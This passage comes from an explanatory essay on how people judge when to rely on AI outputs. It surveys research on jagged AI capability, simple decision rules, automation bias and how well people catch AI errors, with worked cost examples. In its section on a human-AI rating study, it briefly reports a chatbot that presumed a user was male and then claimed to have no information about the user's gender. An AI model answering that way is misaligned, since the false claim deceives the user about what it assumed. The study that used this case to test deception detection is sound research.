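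Suppose a chatbot answers 95% of benefit questions correctly. Five in six questions concern rules that apply across the United Kingdom, and it gets 98% of those right. The rest concern rules that differ in Scotland, and it gets only 80% of those right. With the carer's costs and a 60% catch rate, she would check every answer if she knew only the chatbot's overall accuracy, at an average cost of £44.20 per question. If she could tell the two kinds of question apart, she would accept the UK-wide answers and check only the Scottish ones, and her average cost would fall to about £36. With a 20% catch rate, she would accept every answer if she knew only the overall accuracy, at an average cost of £50. Accepting the UK-wide answers and working out the Scottish ones herself would reduce that to £40.

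*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) builds an economic theory around this unevenness. In the model, tasks lie along a line, and the AI has the right answer at scattered points. It estimates the answers between them, so its expected error is small near a known point and largest halfway between two. Using the AI is worthwhile when the expected squared error at the user's own task is below a limit, q, which is higher when mistakes do little harm or verification is easy. In these terms, a user can estimate q from a chart about stakes and verification, but the chart doesn't show whether the expected squared error at her task is above or below q.

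Gans illustrates the problem with a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone walking across spends 80% of the distance on long spans, so the average span under her feet is 6.8 metres. If she can't see the spans and her limit is an average of 6 metres, she should stay off the bridge, even though the 5-metre average is below her limit. If she can see them, she can use the short spans and avoid the long ones. In the same way, an AI that is too unreliable to use blindly can be valuable to someone who knows where it is reliable.

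Doubling the number of supports shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but the walker still spends 80% of her time on the 4-metre spans. A more capable model may therefore make smaller errors that are no easier to locate. In the theory, knowing where the errors are becomes less valuable as the AI improves, because there are fewer tasks where using it would be a mistake.

Gans also considers a slower "reasoning" mode, which costs more per task but reduces the error. If this mode is ever worth its cost, a user who can see the expected error should take the quick answer when the error is low and pay for reasoning when it is moderate. When the error is very high, she may do best without the AI. In the carer's calculation, checking is likewise the best choice when the chance of error is moderate. A rule with three verdicts therefore has a sensible form, provided its questions track the chance of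 error.

This theory has no data behind it, and some of its conclusions depend on debatable assumptions. The bridge's average is misleading because the engineer counts spans instead of metres walked. A benchmark that sampled questions in proportion to how often users ask them would not have this fault. The benefit example does not assume unrepresentative sampling, because its 95% is the true average over the questions people ask.

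Under the theory, telling people to avoid a task also carries a risk. If users learn only from the tasks they give the AI, and what they learn applies only to similar tasks, they may never discover that a newer model can do the ones they avoid. A 2023 chart with a task still marked "unsafe" could have this effect, because people who follow it collect no evidence against it.

### When a few questions are enough

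People won't calculate five quantities before using a chatbot's answer, and if they tried, they would have to guess p and d. A defender of simple rules can therefore argue that a few well-chosen questions may lead to better decisions than an elaborate calculation with poor inputs.

Research on heuristics, simple decision methods that ignore some of the available information, supports this. In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) reviewed cases in which using less information made judgments more accurate, and argued that a heuristic's success depends on the environment in which people use it. One reason less information can help is that a complex model built from a small sample learns accidental features of those cases along with the real patterns, and then predicts new cases badly. This is called overfitting, and a simpler rule is less prone to it.

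The closest relative of a triage chart in this research is the fast-and-frugal tree. It asks one question at a time, and at least one answer to every question leads straight to a decision. Phillips, Neth and colleagues (2017), in *FFTrees*, give an example that sorts patients by their risk of heart disease:

1. Does a scan of blood flow to the heart show a defect? If so, the patient is high-risk.
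2. If not, does the patient have chest pain? If so, the patient is low-risk.
3. If not, does an X-ray test show any coloured major vessels? If so, the patient is high-risk, and otherwise low-risk.

The researchers' software selected the second question because it helped to sort the patients in this dataset, even though the question seems backwards. The tree classifies a patient with a normal scan and chest pain as low-risk, whatever the third test shows. A standard statistical model would combine all its measurements in a formula, so a bad result on one test could outweigh a good result on another.

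Phillips and colleagues built such trees for ten datasets, on subjects from heart disease to credit, using half of each dataset to build the tree and half to test it. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. The trees averaged 0.83, the same as two much more complex methods, regularised regression and random forests, and needed an average of 1.76 questions to reach a decision. On the heart disease data, though, they scored 0.78, against 0.81 for random forests. In software engineering, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2018) found in *Applications of Psychological Science for Actionable Analytics* that trees of five lines or fewer beat established methods for predicting which code contains defects.

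Complicated models have the most trouble with small samples. *Integrating and Testing Natural Frequencies, Naïve Bayes, and Fast-and-Frugal Trees* (Woike, Hoffrage and Martignon, 2017) tested diagnostic rules on 11 medical datasets, building them from 15%, 50% or 85% of the patients. One method looked up earlier patients with exactly the same combination of findings. This uses all the information, but a small sample may contain few such patients or none. Fast-and-frugal trees usually did better than this method on sensitivity and specificity, and sample size affected them less. But naïve Bayes, another simple method, which uses every finding but treats them as independent, had the highest percentage of correct diagnoses at every sample size, and several kinds of tree did no better on this measure than looking up matching patients.

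The choice of exits also affects which errors a tree makes. A tree in which every early exit leads to "ill" misses few ill patients but raises many false alarms, and one in which every early exit leads to "healthy" does the opposite. Woike and colleagues note that a lopsided tree may be right when one kind of error is much worse than the other. Likewise, a triage rule for tax advice should flag outputs more readily than one for birthday speeches.

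All of this depends on the cues being valid, meaning that the answers to the rule's questions differ between the cases it is supposed to separate. In two of the 11 medical datasets, the findings carried almost no information about the disease, and every method, simple or complex, performed at about chance. Phillips and colleagues point out that trees also do badly when many weak cues are informative only in combination. Errors in chatbot answers might be like that, with no single telling sign.

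Tiulkanov's chart has the form of a fast-and-frugal tree, since each of its three questions has an answer that ends the process. But Phillips's and Woike's teams used cases with known outcomes to choose their questions, the order and which answers would end the process, while Tiulkanov relied on judgment. The research therefore supports making a rule short once someone has found good questions, but not assuming that a short list of reasonable questions will work.

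The trees' task was also easier than a triage rule's. A computer read each patient's test results from a table, so two users could not answer the same question differently, and no user could ignore the tree's classification. The experiments show that short rules can sort cases correctly, which is only one of the three requirements for a triage rule.

Simple trees have a practical advantage when a technology changes quickly. Phillips and colleagues imagine a doctor whose tree suddenly becomes much less accurate. She can check how each question sorted her patients and find the question that has stopped working. An organisation could do the same with a triage rule after a model update, but only if it had recorded how users answered each question and which outputs turned out to be wrong.

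## Judging whether the AI can do the task

Few users have records of that kind. The carer has never seen a chatbot's results on Scottish benefit questions, so she has to guess p, the chance that its answer is right. She could judge that the AI can do a task it fails at, or that it can't do a task it does well. Two habits lead people into both mistakes. They expect an AI to struggle where a person would, and they expect an AI that succeeded at one task to succeed at others that look similar.

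### Hard for people, hard for the AI?

The first habit works well with other people, since somebody who can solve a quadratic equation can almost certainly add two fractions. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) tested whether people reason about AI this way. They took 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school maths test and measured each problem's human difficulty as the share of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, got 82% of the problems right, but its success had almost no relation to human difficulty. It failed about a fifth of the problems that nearly everyone could solve and about a fifth of those that most people got wrong.

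The researchers then paid people for accurate predictions. For every 10 percentage points harder a problem was for humans, the 222 participants predicting a random person's success lowered their estimate by 6.5 points. The 911 predicting ChatGPT's success lowered theirs by 3.2 points. This second group evidently realised that ChatGPT differed from a person, but the right adjustment was close to zero. Participants also lost more confidence in ChatGPT after seeing it fail an easy problem than a hard one, and gained more after seeing it solve a hard problem than an easy one.

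A second experiment tested whether experience corrects the habit. Participants assigned 60 maths problems, one at a time, to either a human or an AI, and saw after each choice whether it had succeeded. The AI was right 66% of the time on both types of problem, while humans were right 78% of the time on problems labelled "blue" and 23% of the time on those labelled "green". The best policy was therefore to give blue problems to humans and green ones to the AI. When the AI had a name and "typed" its answers, 55% of participants ended up with this policy and 34% gave everything to the AI. When the researchers presented the AI as a "black box" with no human features, 73% ended up with the best policy and 15% gave everything to the AI.

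With only 117 participants, those percentages are rough. The mistake also made little difference to the score. Over the 20 problems in the final round, giving everything to the AI would have produced 13.2 right answers on average, compared with 14.4 under the best policy and 10.1 if everything went to humans.

Strange errors can push people towards that more serious mistake. Dreyfuss and Raux also showed parents useless answers from Dewey, a real chatbot for parenting questions. Some of the errors were more human than others. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, a person might misunderstand and explain where to fit it, but would be much less likely to talk about brands of baby food. Of the participants who saw the more human errors, 49% later chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39% of those who saw the odder ones. Other parents had rated the two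 kinds as equally useless. Most of Dewey's answers were very useful, but participants who had just watched it fail had little way of knowing that.

Models newer than GPT-3.5 still had uneven abilities. *Artificial Effort* (2026) tested language models on small tasks that economists use to make people exert effort. The models added three small numbers correctly every time but did badly at counting zeros, a visual search task that people find less demanding than the sums.

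### From one answer to the next

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan studied the second habit in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024). Respondents estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and revised their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments on questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law to logic puzzles.

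For most random pairs of questions, seeing the AI's answer to the first didn't change anyone's estimate of how it would do on the second. This is sensible, because an answer about a television sitcom reveals little about ability at arithmetic. BERT, a small language model trained on the responses, could often predict from the text which pairs would change people's estimates. Given one pair that did and one that didn't, it would pick the one that did about 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a method that used only whether the first answer was correct.

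The models' failures didn't follow the same pattern. Llama-2 70B, for example, correctly tracked which footballers had swapped positions in one puzzle, then failed another with almost the same wording. People who saw the first answer became more confident that the model would get the second right.

A better model can produce worse results if its user overestimates what it can do. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can only do arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus, but not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. A user who realizes that the first model can only do arithmetic asks it nothing else and gets no wrong answers. She then sees the second model solve a multivariable calculus problem, concludes that it can do all mathematics, and asks it equal numbers of arithmetic, single-variable and multivariable questions. A third of its answers are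 wrong, although it is at least as good as the first model on every question.

To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers used BERT's predictions in place of human judgments and scored eight models. A model scored well if people would be confident about the answers it got right and doubtful about those it got wrong. For a user willing to rely on any answer she thinks more likely right than wrong, GPT-4 scored best, at 0.569. For a user who wants to be 99% sure, doubt about wrong answers counts 99 times as much as confidence in right ones. For this user, GPT-4 scored worst, at 0.379, and Alpaca, a much weaker model, scored best, at 0.392.

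Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can create false confidence when mistakes are costly, but their evidence is fairly weak. The gap between the best and worst models is tiny, and their scaling of the score largely cancels out how many errors each model makes. At the 99% setting, the score measures little except how much people would doubt the wrong answers. GPT-4's errors were slightly harder to foresee than Alpaca's, but a cautious user could still get fewer wrong answers from GPT-4 in total.

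### Predicting what an AI would choose

Some tasks have no single right answer. If the carer asks an AI to choose between two day centres for her father, she needs to know whether it would choose as she would. He, Shorrer and Xia (2026), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, report a laboratory experiment from January 2025 in which 300 Americans made nine choices involving small sums of money. They then predicted what GPT-4o would choose on average for a busy user, and earned a bonus if they came within 10%. Three of the nine problems show the pattern:

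| Problem | People's average choice | Average prediction for GPT-4o | GPT-4o's average choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens to give a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Tokens to bet, out of 100, on a 35% chance of tripling them | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| How often to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |

In all nine, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. On a scale from 0 (matching the human average) to 1 (matching GPT-4o), the predictions scored between 0.08 and 0.20. Participants also projected their own tastes onto the AI, so generous people expected it to be generous. Those with more experience of AI did not predict its choices any better. When a second group of 300 predicted other people's choices instead, they projected their own tastes to a similar degree but were much more accurate.

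GPT-4o had to answer without reasoning first, and newer models may choose differently. He and colleagues accept that future models may come closer to what people expect. They think people's tendency to project their own tastes onto the AI will last longer, because two people with different tastes will make different predictions about the same AI, and at least one of them must be wrong.

### The consultants' experiment

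The best-known demonstration of the harm that misclassifying tasks can do is a 2023 experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The researchers coined the term "jagged technological frontier" for the uneven boundary between what AI can and can't do. One of them, Mollick, later wrote the list of uses described earlier.

*Dell'Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026) summarizes the experiment, in which some consultants worked without AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. One assignment was to develop a product and plan its launch, which GPT-4 could do well. Consultants with AI completed 12.2% more of the subtasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of 40% higher quality. The other assignment was a business case that required them to combine a spreadsheet with interview notes.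 Without AI, 84.5% of consultants got the right answer, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups with AI.

Both assignments resembled the consultants' normal work, so nothing obvious showed that the second was unsuitable for GPT-4. But the researchers had designed it so that GPT-4 would fail, so the experiment can't show how often consultants meet such tasks. These figures also don't distinguish consultants who misjudged what GPT-4 could do from those who checked its answer and missed the mistake. *Organization Science* published the research in March 2026 (D3 at Harvard, 2026), when the model tested was three years old. The results are still good evidence that professionals can misjudge which tasks AI can do, but they don't show which tasks current models can do.

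### Developers who misjudged the time saved

mySociety's and Bowman's rules require a different judgment, which is how much effort a task takes with and without AI. People can get this wrong even after they have finished the work.

In early 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). They worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, yet they believed it had made them 20% faster, as the blogger Dubach recounts. An individual developer would struggle to notice the slowdown, because nobody does the same task both with and without AI.

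METR (2026) started a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools, but considers the results unreliable. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, which probably made AI look less helpful than it was. METR said AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026, but called its data "only very weak evidence" of how much (quoted in Birchtree, *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, 2026).

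Data from the second trial hint that developers have some idea which tasks AI will help with, even when they are wrong about how much time it saves. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated that AI made work 6% faster overall, but 12% faster on tasks where developers had predicted a substantial time saving. They made those predictions before anyone knew whether AI would be allowed. The refusals could have distorted this comparison too.

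### When human judgment is a good guide

If people assume that tasks that are hard for humans are also hard for AI, errors on easy tasks should discourage them from using it more than errors on hard tasks do. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested this with 577 people in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* and found little evidence of this effect. Participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. It made one, three or five errors, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success.

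Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. But participants who had seen errors on easy diagrams bid 23 cents on average, and those who had seen errors on hard ones bid 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a questionnaire, errors on easy diagrams did lower people's general expectations of AI more than errors on hard ones, so projection may affect opinions more than spending. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept an odd pattern of errors if they can see it clearly. For example, people aren't confused that a calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but can't hold a conversation.

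The bids also changed surprisingly little with the tool's success rate. A try is worth 45 cents if the tool succeeds 90% of the time and 25 cents if it succeeds half the time, but bids fell by only 6 cents instead of 20. Participants had to write their own prompts, so the demonstration was only a rough guide to their chances. Even so, they seem to have given too little weight to how often the tool failed, whichever diagrams it failed on.

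In some kinds of task, people and AI struggle with the same things. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compared 142 people with 46 language models on questions about everyday cause and effect. People got 71% right, and the models tended to fail on the same questions that people got wrong. A person who found one of these questions confusing would have good reason to doubt a model's answer to it.

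The best evidence in favour of human judgment comes from scientists. For *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026), specialists wrote 405 questions about the outcomes of recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Fifteen models without web access got between 14% and 26% right, and a separate group of experts, each answering questions in their own subfield, got about 20% right. The experts also rated how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment. They got about 5% of the questions they rated least feasible right, and about 80% of those they rated most feasible.

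The models were also more accurate on questions that the experts had rated more feasible or less difficult, whereas the models' own ratings bore little relation to whether their answers were right. Dreyfuss and Raux found the opposite with school mathematics.

The reason may be that questions can be hard in different ways. The experts in SciPredict rated the question, not the AI, and called a result feasible to predict when it followed from established principles. When it doesn't, the information needed for an answer may not exist yet, for a person or a machine. Long multiplication is hard for people because they calculate slowly and lose their place, weaknesses a computer need not share. Human difficulty would then be a useful warning when a question is ambiguous or lacks information, but a poor one when it only requires memory or patience. None of these experiments tested that explanation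 directly.

If it is right, "Does the answer follow from something already established?" would be a better question for a triage rule than "Is this task difficult?" But SciPredict's experts had specialist knowledge. A benefits adviser would know whether a published rule determines the father's entitlement or whether it depends on an official's discretion, but his daughter probably wouldn't.

### Measuring abilities instead of guessing them

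Researchers have also tried to measure whether an AI can do a task instead of relying on intuition. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rate what a question demands on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of a field and how unusual the question is. Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to "5 or above". They also run each AI on 16,108 rated questions to estimate its ability on the same scales.

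Comparing the AI's ability profile with the task's demand profile gives a prediction of whether the AI will succeed. Suppose an AI has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The AI will probably fail, because the task demands 4 on the second scale and the AI's ability is only 2. An average of the four abilities would hide this shortfall. In tests on 15 language models, predictions based on the ratings were more accurate than those of other automated methods, especially for unfamiliar kinds of task.

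*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) proposes a similar procedure, in which employers would assess the demands of a job and compare them with the profiles of candidate AI systems. This could give an organisation a better basis for its traffic lights than a committee's impressions. It is less suited to the carer's problem, because Zhou and colleagues divide knowledge into five broad branches, and a model could score highly on the relevant one while confusing Scottish benefits with English ones. Somebody must also measure each new model before anyone can use its profile.

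### Why lists of tasks expire

A rule that names tasks can be correct when written and wrong a year later. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) tests AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, on real freelance projects that clients had paid for. It measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21%.

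The effect on a user's best choice can be large. Suppose a shopkeeper can pay a freelancer £300 for a piece of design work or have an AI try it first at negligible cost. Checking the result costs £20 of his time and catches 90% of failures, after which he hires the freelancer. A failure that he misses costs him £600. The formulas from the previous section give these expected costs:

| Chance that the AI succeeds | Accept its work unchecked | Try the AI and check | Hire the freelancer |
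|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | £585 | £342 | £300 |
| 21% | £474 | £281 | £300 |
| 41.3% | £352 | £214 | £300 |

"Don't use AI for design work" would have been good advice for him in October 2025, but following it in November 2026 would cost him £86 a job. He would also lose £42 a job if he kept trying the AI first after switching to a cheap model that succeeded only 2.5% of the time. Accepting the work unchecked is the worst option even at a 41.3% success rate, so the rule should change from "don't use" to "check first".

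These success rates are averages over many kinds of project, and his project might be much easier or harder for an AI. But they show how quickly p can change while the stakes and the effort needed to check stay the same.

METR also measures the change by "time horizon" in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026). A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that it completes half the time. On METR's tasks, which are mostly about software, the horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set. METR estimates that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold in a year. An organisation that reviews its list of approved tasks every January could, by December, be relying on a horizon a tenth of the current one.

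Even recent reviews can be out of date. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, published in July, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) gave the doubling time for AI's task horizon as roughly seven months, which would mean only a threefold increase in a year. They also listed long tasks among the areas where people keep a decisive advantage, partly because the best agents in a 2024 test completed about 30% of the tasks in a simulated software company. AI can now do long tasks, but the point still has some force as a warning about reliability. The review cites an estimate that the horizon for 80% success is about a quarter as long as the one for 50%. If that ratio still applies, a 27-hour horizon at 50% success would be about seven hours at 80%.

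Other warnings have also gone out of date. When researchers created GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, in late 2023, experts scored 65% and the best model 39%. By December 2024, OpenAI's o3 had reached 87.7%, so a "don't use" label for such questions would have been accurate for only about a year. In March 2025, Zhou and colleagues warned that models able to solve college-level mathematics could still struggle with basic arithmetic. About a year later, the models in *Artificial Effort* made no mistakes on simple addition, although a warning about counting zeros would still have been justified.

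A list of tasks therefore needs a date, the name of the model it applies to, and somebody responsible for retesting it. An organisation could keep a set of past tasks with known answers and rerun them whenever the model changes. The set should include tasks the organisation currently forbids, because users who obey a ban won't discover that the model can now do the task. Tiulkanov's chart avoids this problem by naming no tasks, but it depends almost entirely on whether users can recognise a wrong answer when they check it.

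## Checking the output: how many errors people catch

To verify an answer, a user must know enough to recognise a mistake, have something to check the answer against, and actually check it. The carer could open the official page on benefits without knowing that Scotland has its own rules. Or she could know about the Scottish rules and have the page bookmarked, but decide late at night that the chatbot's four paragraphs look fine. She could answer "yes, I can verify it" on a chart in either case, so her answer wouldn't show which condition was missing.

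A user's catch rate depends on all three conditions. In the earlier calculation, lowering the carer's catch rate from 60% to 20% could change her best choice, so it matters which figure is more realistic.

### The same questions with and without AI help

The largest recent study of this kind is *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026). It collected 35,613 judgements from 416 paid online raters on 3,957 items. Some items were factual questions or reasoning puzzles, and others were about AI behaviour, such as whether a chatbot's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse an instruction. At least three people judged each item in each condition, and the researchers treated their most common answer as a committee's verdict.

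One group of raters had no help. A second group saw up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, in random order, each with a short reason. A third group worked with Gemini 3 Flash, which split the question into parts and filled in the answers it was confident about. The raters then edited these and answered the rest.

| Committee accuracy | No help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| All items, candidate answers from Sonnet | 62.5% | 61.7% |
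| Items Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| All items, question split up by Gemini | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Items Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy barely moved because two large changes almost cancelled out. Sonnet alone was wrong on 34.7% of the items. Committees with its help did 16.1 percentage points worse on those, which lowered their overall accuracy by 5.6 points. On the items Sonnet got right, they did 7.3 points better, which raised it by 4.8 points. An organisation that measured only overall accuracy would see a drop of 0.8 points and miss that its reviewers were correcting far fewer of the AI's mistakes.

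The 36.7% is how often raters without help reached the right answer. It isn't a catch rate, because they had no AI answer to check. The 20.6% is closer to a catch rate, but the candidates on a rater's screen could differ from the Sonnet answer that the researchers scored. A committee that rejected every candidate and then gave a different wrong answer would also count as failing.

In one item, a chatbot gave a user an answer about eating disorders that presumed the user was male, then said it had no information about the user's gender. All three raters without help recognised the second message as deceptive. Of the three raters with help, two chose a wrong candidate, even though the correct reading was listed. Across the deception items where the candidate Sonnet ranked first was wrong and another was right, raters who picked a listed candidate chose the right one only 11% of the time. They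 couldn't see Sonnet's ranking, so they weren't simply deferring to it. They may have found Sonnet's reasoning persuasive or made the same mistake themselves.

Accuracy fell most on 300 factual questions of the kind people can answer with a few web searches. Committees that saw Sonnet's candidate answers scored 26.3 points lower than those without help. Sonnet had no web access when it produced the candidates, so all of them could be wrong. Shi and colleagues don't know which raters searched the web, but a likely explanation is that people with no answer looked one up, while people with three plausible answers picked one without searching, even though they could have.

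The comparison between conditions is observational. The researchers ran the conditions as separate studies and can't show that they assigned raters at random, so differences between the groups may explain part of the result. They also chose datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%, to leave room for people to improve on the AI. Help would look better on easier tasks. If Sonnet were right 95% of the time and its help changed people's accuracy by the same amounts, overall accuracy would rise by about 6 points, though people would still correct fewer of its errors. Choosing automatically between the human and AI answers added little on average.

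### How much expertise helps

Those raters were not specialists, and many charts make expertise the main requirement for checking. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested the role of expertise with 27 radiologists. The radiologists sorted 50 mammograms into the categories of BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast imaging, after seeing suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The sizes of these two sets come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the society that published the research.

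| Radiologists | Number | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience clearly helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced group chose the wrong category more than half the time. They had the knowledge to judge the image and could see it for themselves.

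The figures compare mammograms that came with right suggestions to mammograms that came with wrong ones, not the same radiologists with and without AI, so the radiologists could have made some of the errors anyway. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, adds that the AI was simulated, that it was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the readings. The experiment is good evidence that wrong advice can mislead experts, but it doesn't show how often this happens in hospitals.

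In another test, expertise seems to have protected people completely. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* had nine readers examine brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in arteries. On some scans, the AI had marked harmless features as suspicious. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of these scans as unremarkable without AI but only 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable both times. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings. Still, experts may find a false mark on a scan easier to dismiss than a wrong category for a whole mammogram, because the mark gives them a particular spot to inspect.

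When an AI leaves something out, the checker has nothing to inspect. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI. On the cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Similarly, if the chatbot lists three benefits and leaves out a fourth, the carer could confirm every statement and still not claim the fourth.

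Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, directly measured how often people catch errors in an AI's output. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI's scores and reasons. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale, and they analysed 26 of these planted errors. The participants disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the AI's correct scores. They caught 29% of the errors that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three, and 55% of those off by four.

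Some conditions made the AI's errors easier to catch. The participants had already scored the videos themselves and knew the AI could be wrong, and the researchers had excluded errors that nobody could detect from the video alone. But video quality is partly a matter of taste, and the participants agreed only moderately before they saw the AI's scores. They also seldom changed their own scores afterwards, so failing to object to a wrong score often did no harm, though it could for a user who has no answer of her own.

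In one of the videos, the narrator also placed the copying of DNA at the wrong stage of cell division. All twelve participants accepted the explanation as essentially correct, though one commented that they didn't know enough to judge. The AI flagged the mistake. The participants were experienced teachers, but catching this error required knowledge of biology. Similarly, an adviser who knows the English benefits system well might approve the chatbot's answer because it matches the rules she knows.

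### Giving the checker something to check against

Checkers did better in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026). A default judgment is a ruling for the party that sued, usually because the other side never responded. Court attorneys in Los Angeles have the expertise and documents to check requests for these judgments, but very little time. They spend an average of about four minutes on each debt case, checking more than a dozen legal requirements. The researchers examined 92 randomly sampled requests, all of which the court had granted, and found six with defects serious enough to prevent a judgment.

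The researchers built an assistant that shows its evidence. For each requirement, it works in four steps:

1. Software retrieves the pages of the case file most likely to be relevant.
2. A language model picks out quotations and tables from those pages.
3. A matching program looks for each one in the original documents and discards any it can't find.
4. The model uses the remaining passages to write a recommendation, with links to the pages they came from.

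Users should therefore never see an invented quotation. A real quotation might still not support the recommendation, but users can read it and judge for themselves.

The researchers randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without the assistant, after 80 minutes of training. Those with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement, a relative gain of 6.0%, and took 25.9% less time. The gains were largest where the evidence was spread over many pages. For example, students with the assistant made 62% fewer errors when checking the balance at the time the original lender wrote off the debt. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some that students working alone had avoided. When the task was only to compare the amounts in two documents, students with the assistant were right 91% of the time, while the assistant alone was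 right 93%.

The students working alone also did fairly well. They rejected the case in 73% of the reviews where it had a disqualifying defect, although there were only 11 such reviews. They were new to this work, but they had an explicit list of requirements and up to ten minutes per case. Worledge and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions were easier than the court's. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that time and a checklist can make up for a lack of experience.

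Shi's raters also saw reasons for the AI's answers, but those reasons came from the same model that had made the mistakes. The law students saw passages from documents that already existed. This may not be the whole explanation, because the two studies differ in many other ways. Still, it suggests that "what will you check this against?" is a better question for a triage rule than "do you have expertise?" The carer could answer it without knowing any benefits law if the chatbot linked to the paragraph containing the figure on the Scottish government's page.

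### When a machine can check the answer

Some outputs can be checked by a computer, so nobody has to read them. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long, too long for anyone to check by hand, but it is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how mathematicians have traditionally checked and rechecked proofs by hand, only to find a tiny error that invalidates the whole argument.

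A day later, the volunteers and researchers who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct. Their statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), gives four grounds:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. It was already in Mathlib, and experts had examined it carefully.
2. The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
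3. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly the statement in Mathlib.
4. Several separately written programs checked the proof and accepted it.

Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one of these programs checked the full proof in less than 28 minutes. The German site KIberblick reported the certification on November 22 in *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) and noted that nobody had yet understood the proof.

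People therefore knew that the proof was correct before anyone could explain why. Experts were still needed, but only to check that the statement in Mathlib really was the Riemann hypothesis. If that statement had been subtly wrong, the computer would have certified a proof of something else. KIberblick points out that Alpöge could not have adapted the statement to suit his proof, because it was already in the library.

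Ordinary software tests are a weaker version of the same idea. A programmer writes down what the program should do, and the computer checks whether it does. Bowman's AI-written program passed all the tests he had given it but was still useless, because they didn't cover everything he wanted. There is no formal statement to check against for much of what people ask chatbots, such as which day centre would suit an elderly father.

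To verify an output, the user therefore needs a reliable test for that particular output and enough knowledge to apply it. Expertise in the subject is not enough, and it is not always necessary. The radiologists were experts and often failed, while someone who knew no number theory could have run the checking programs on the Riemann proof.

### Why rare errors are harder to spot

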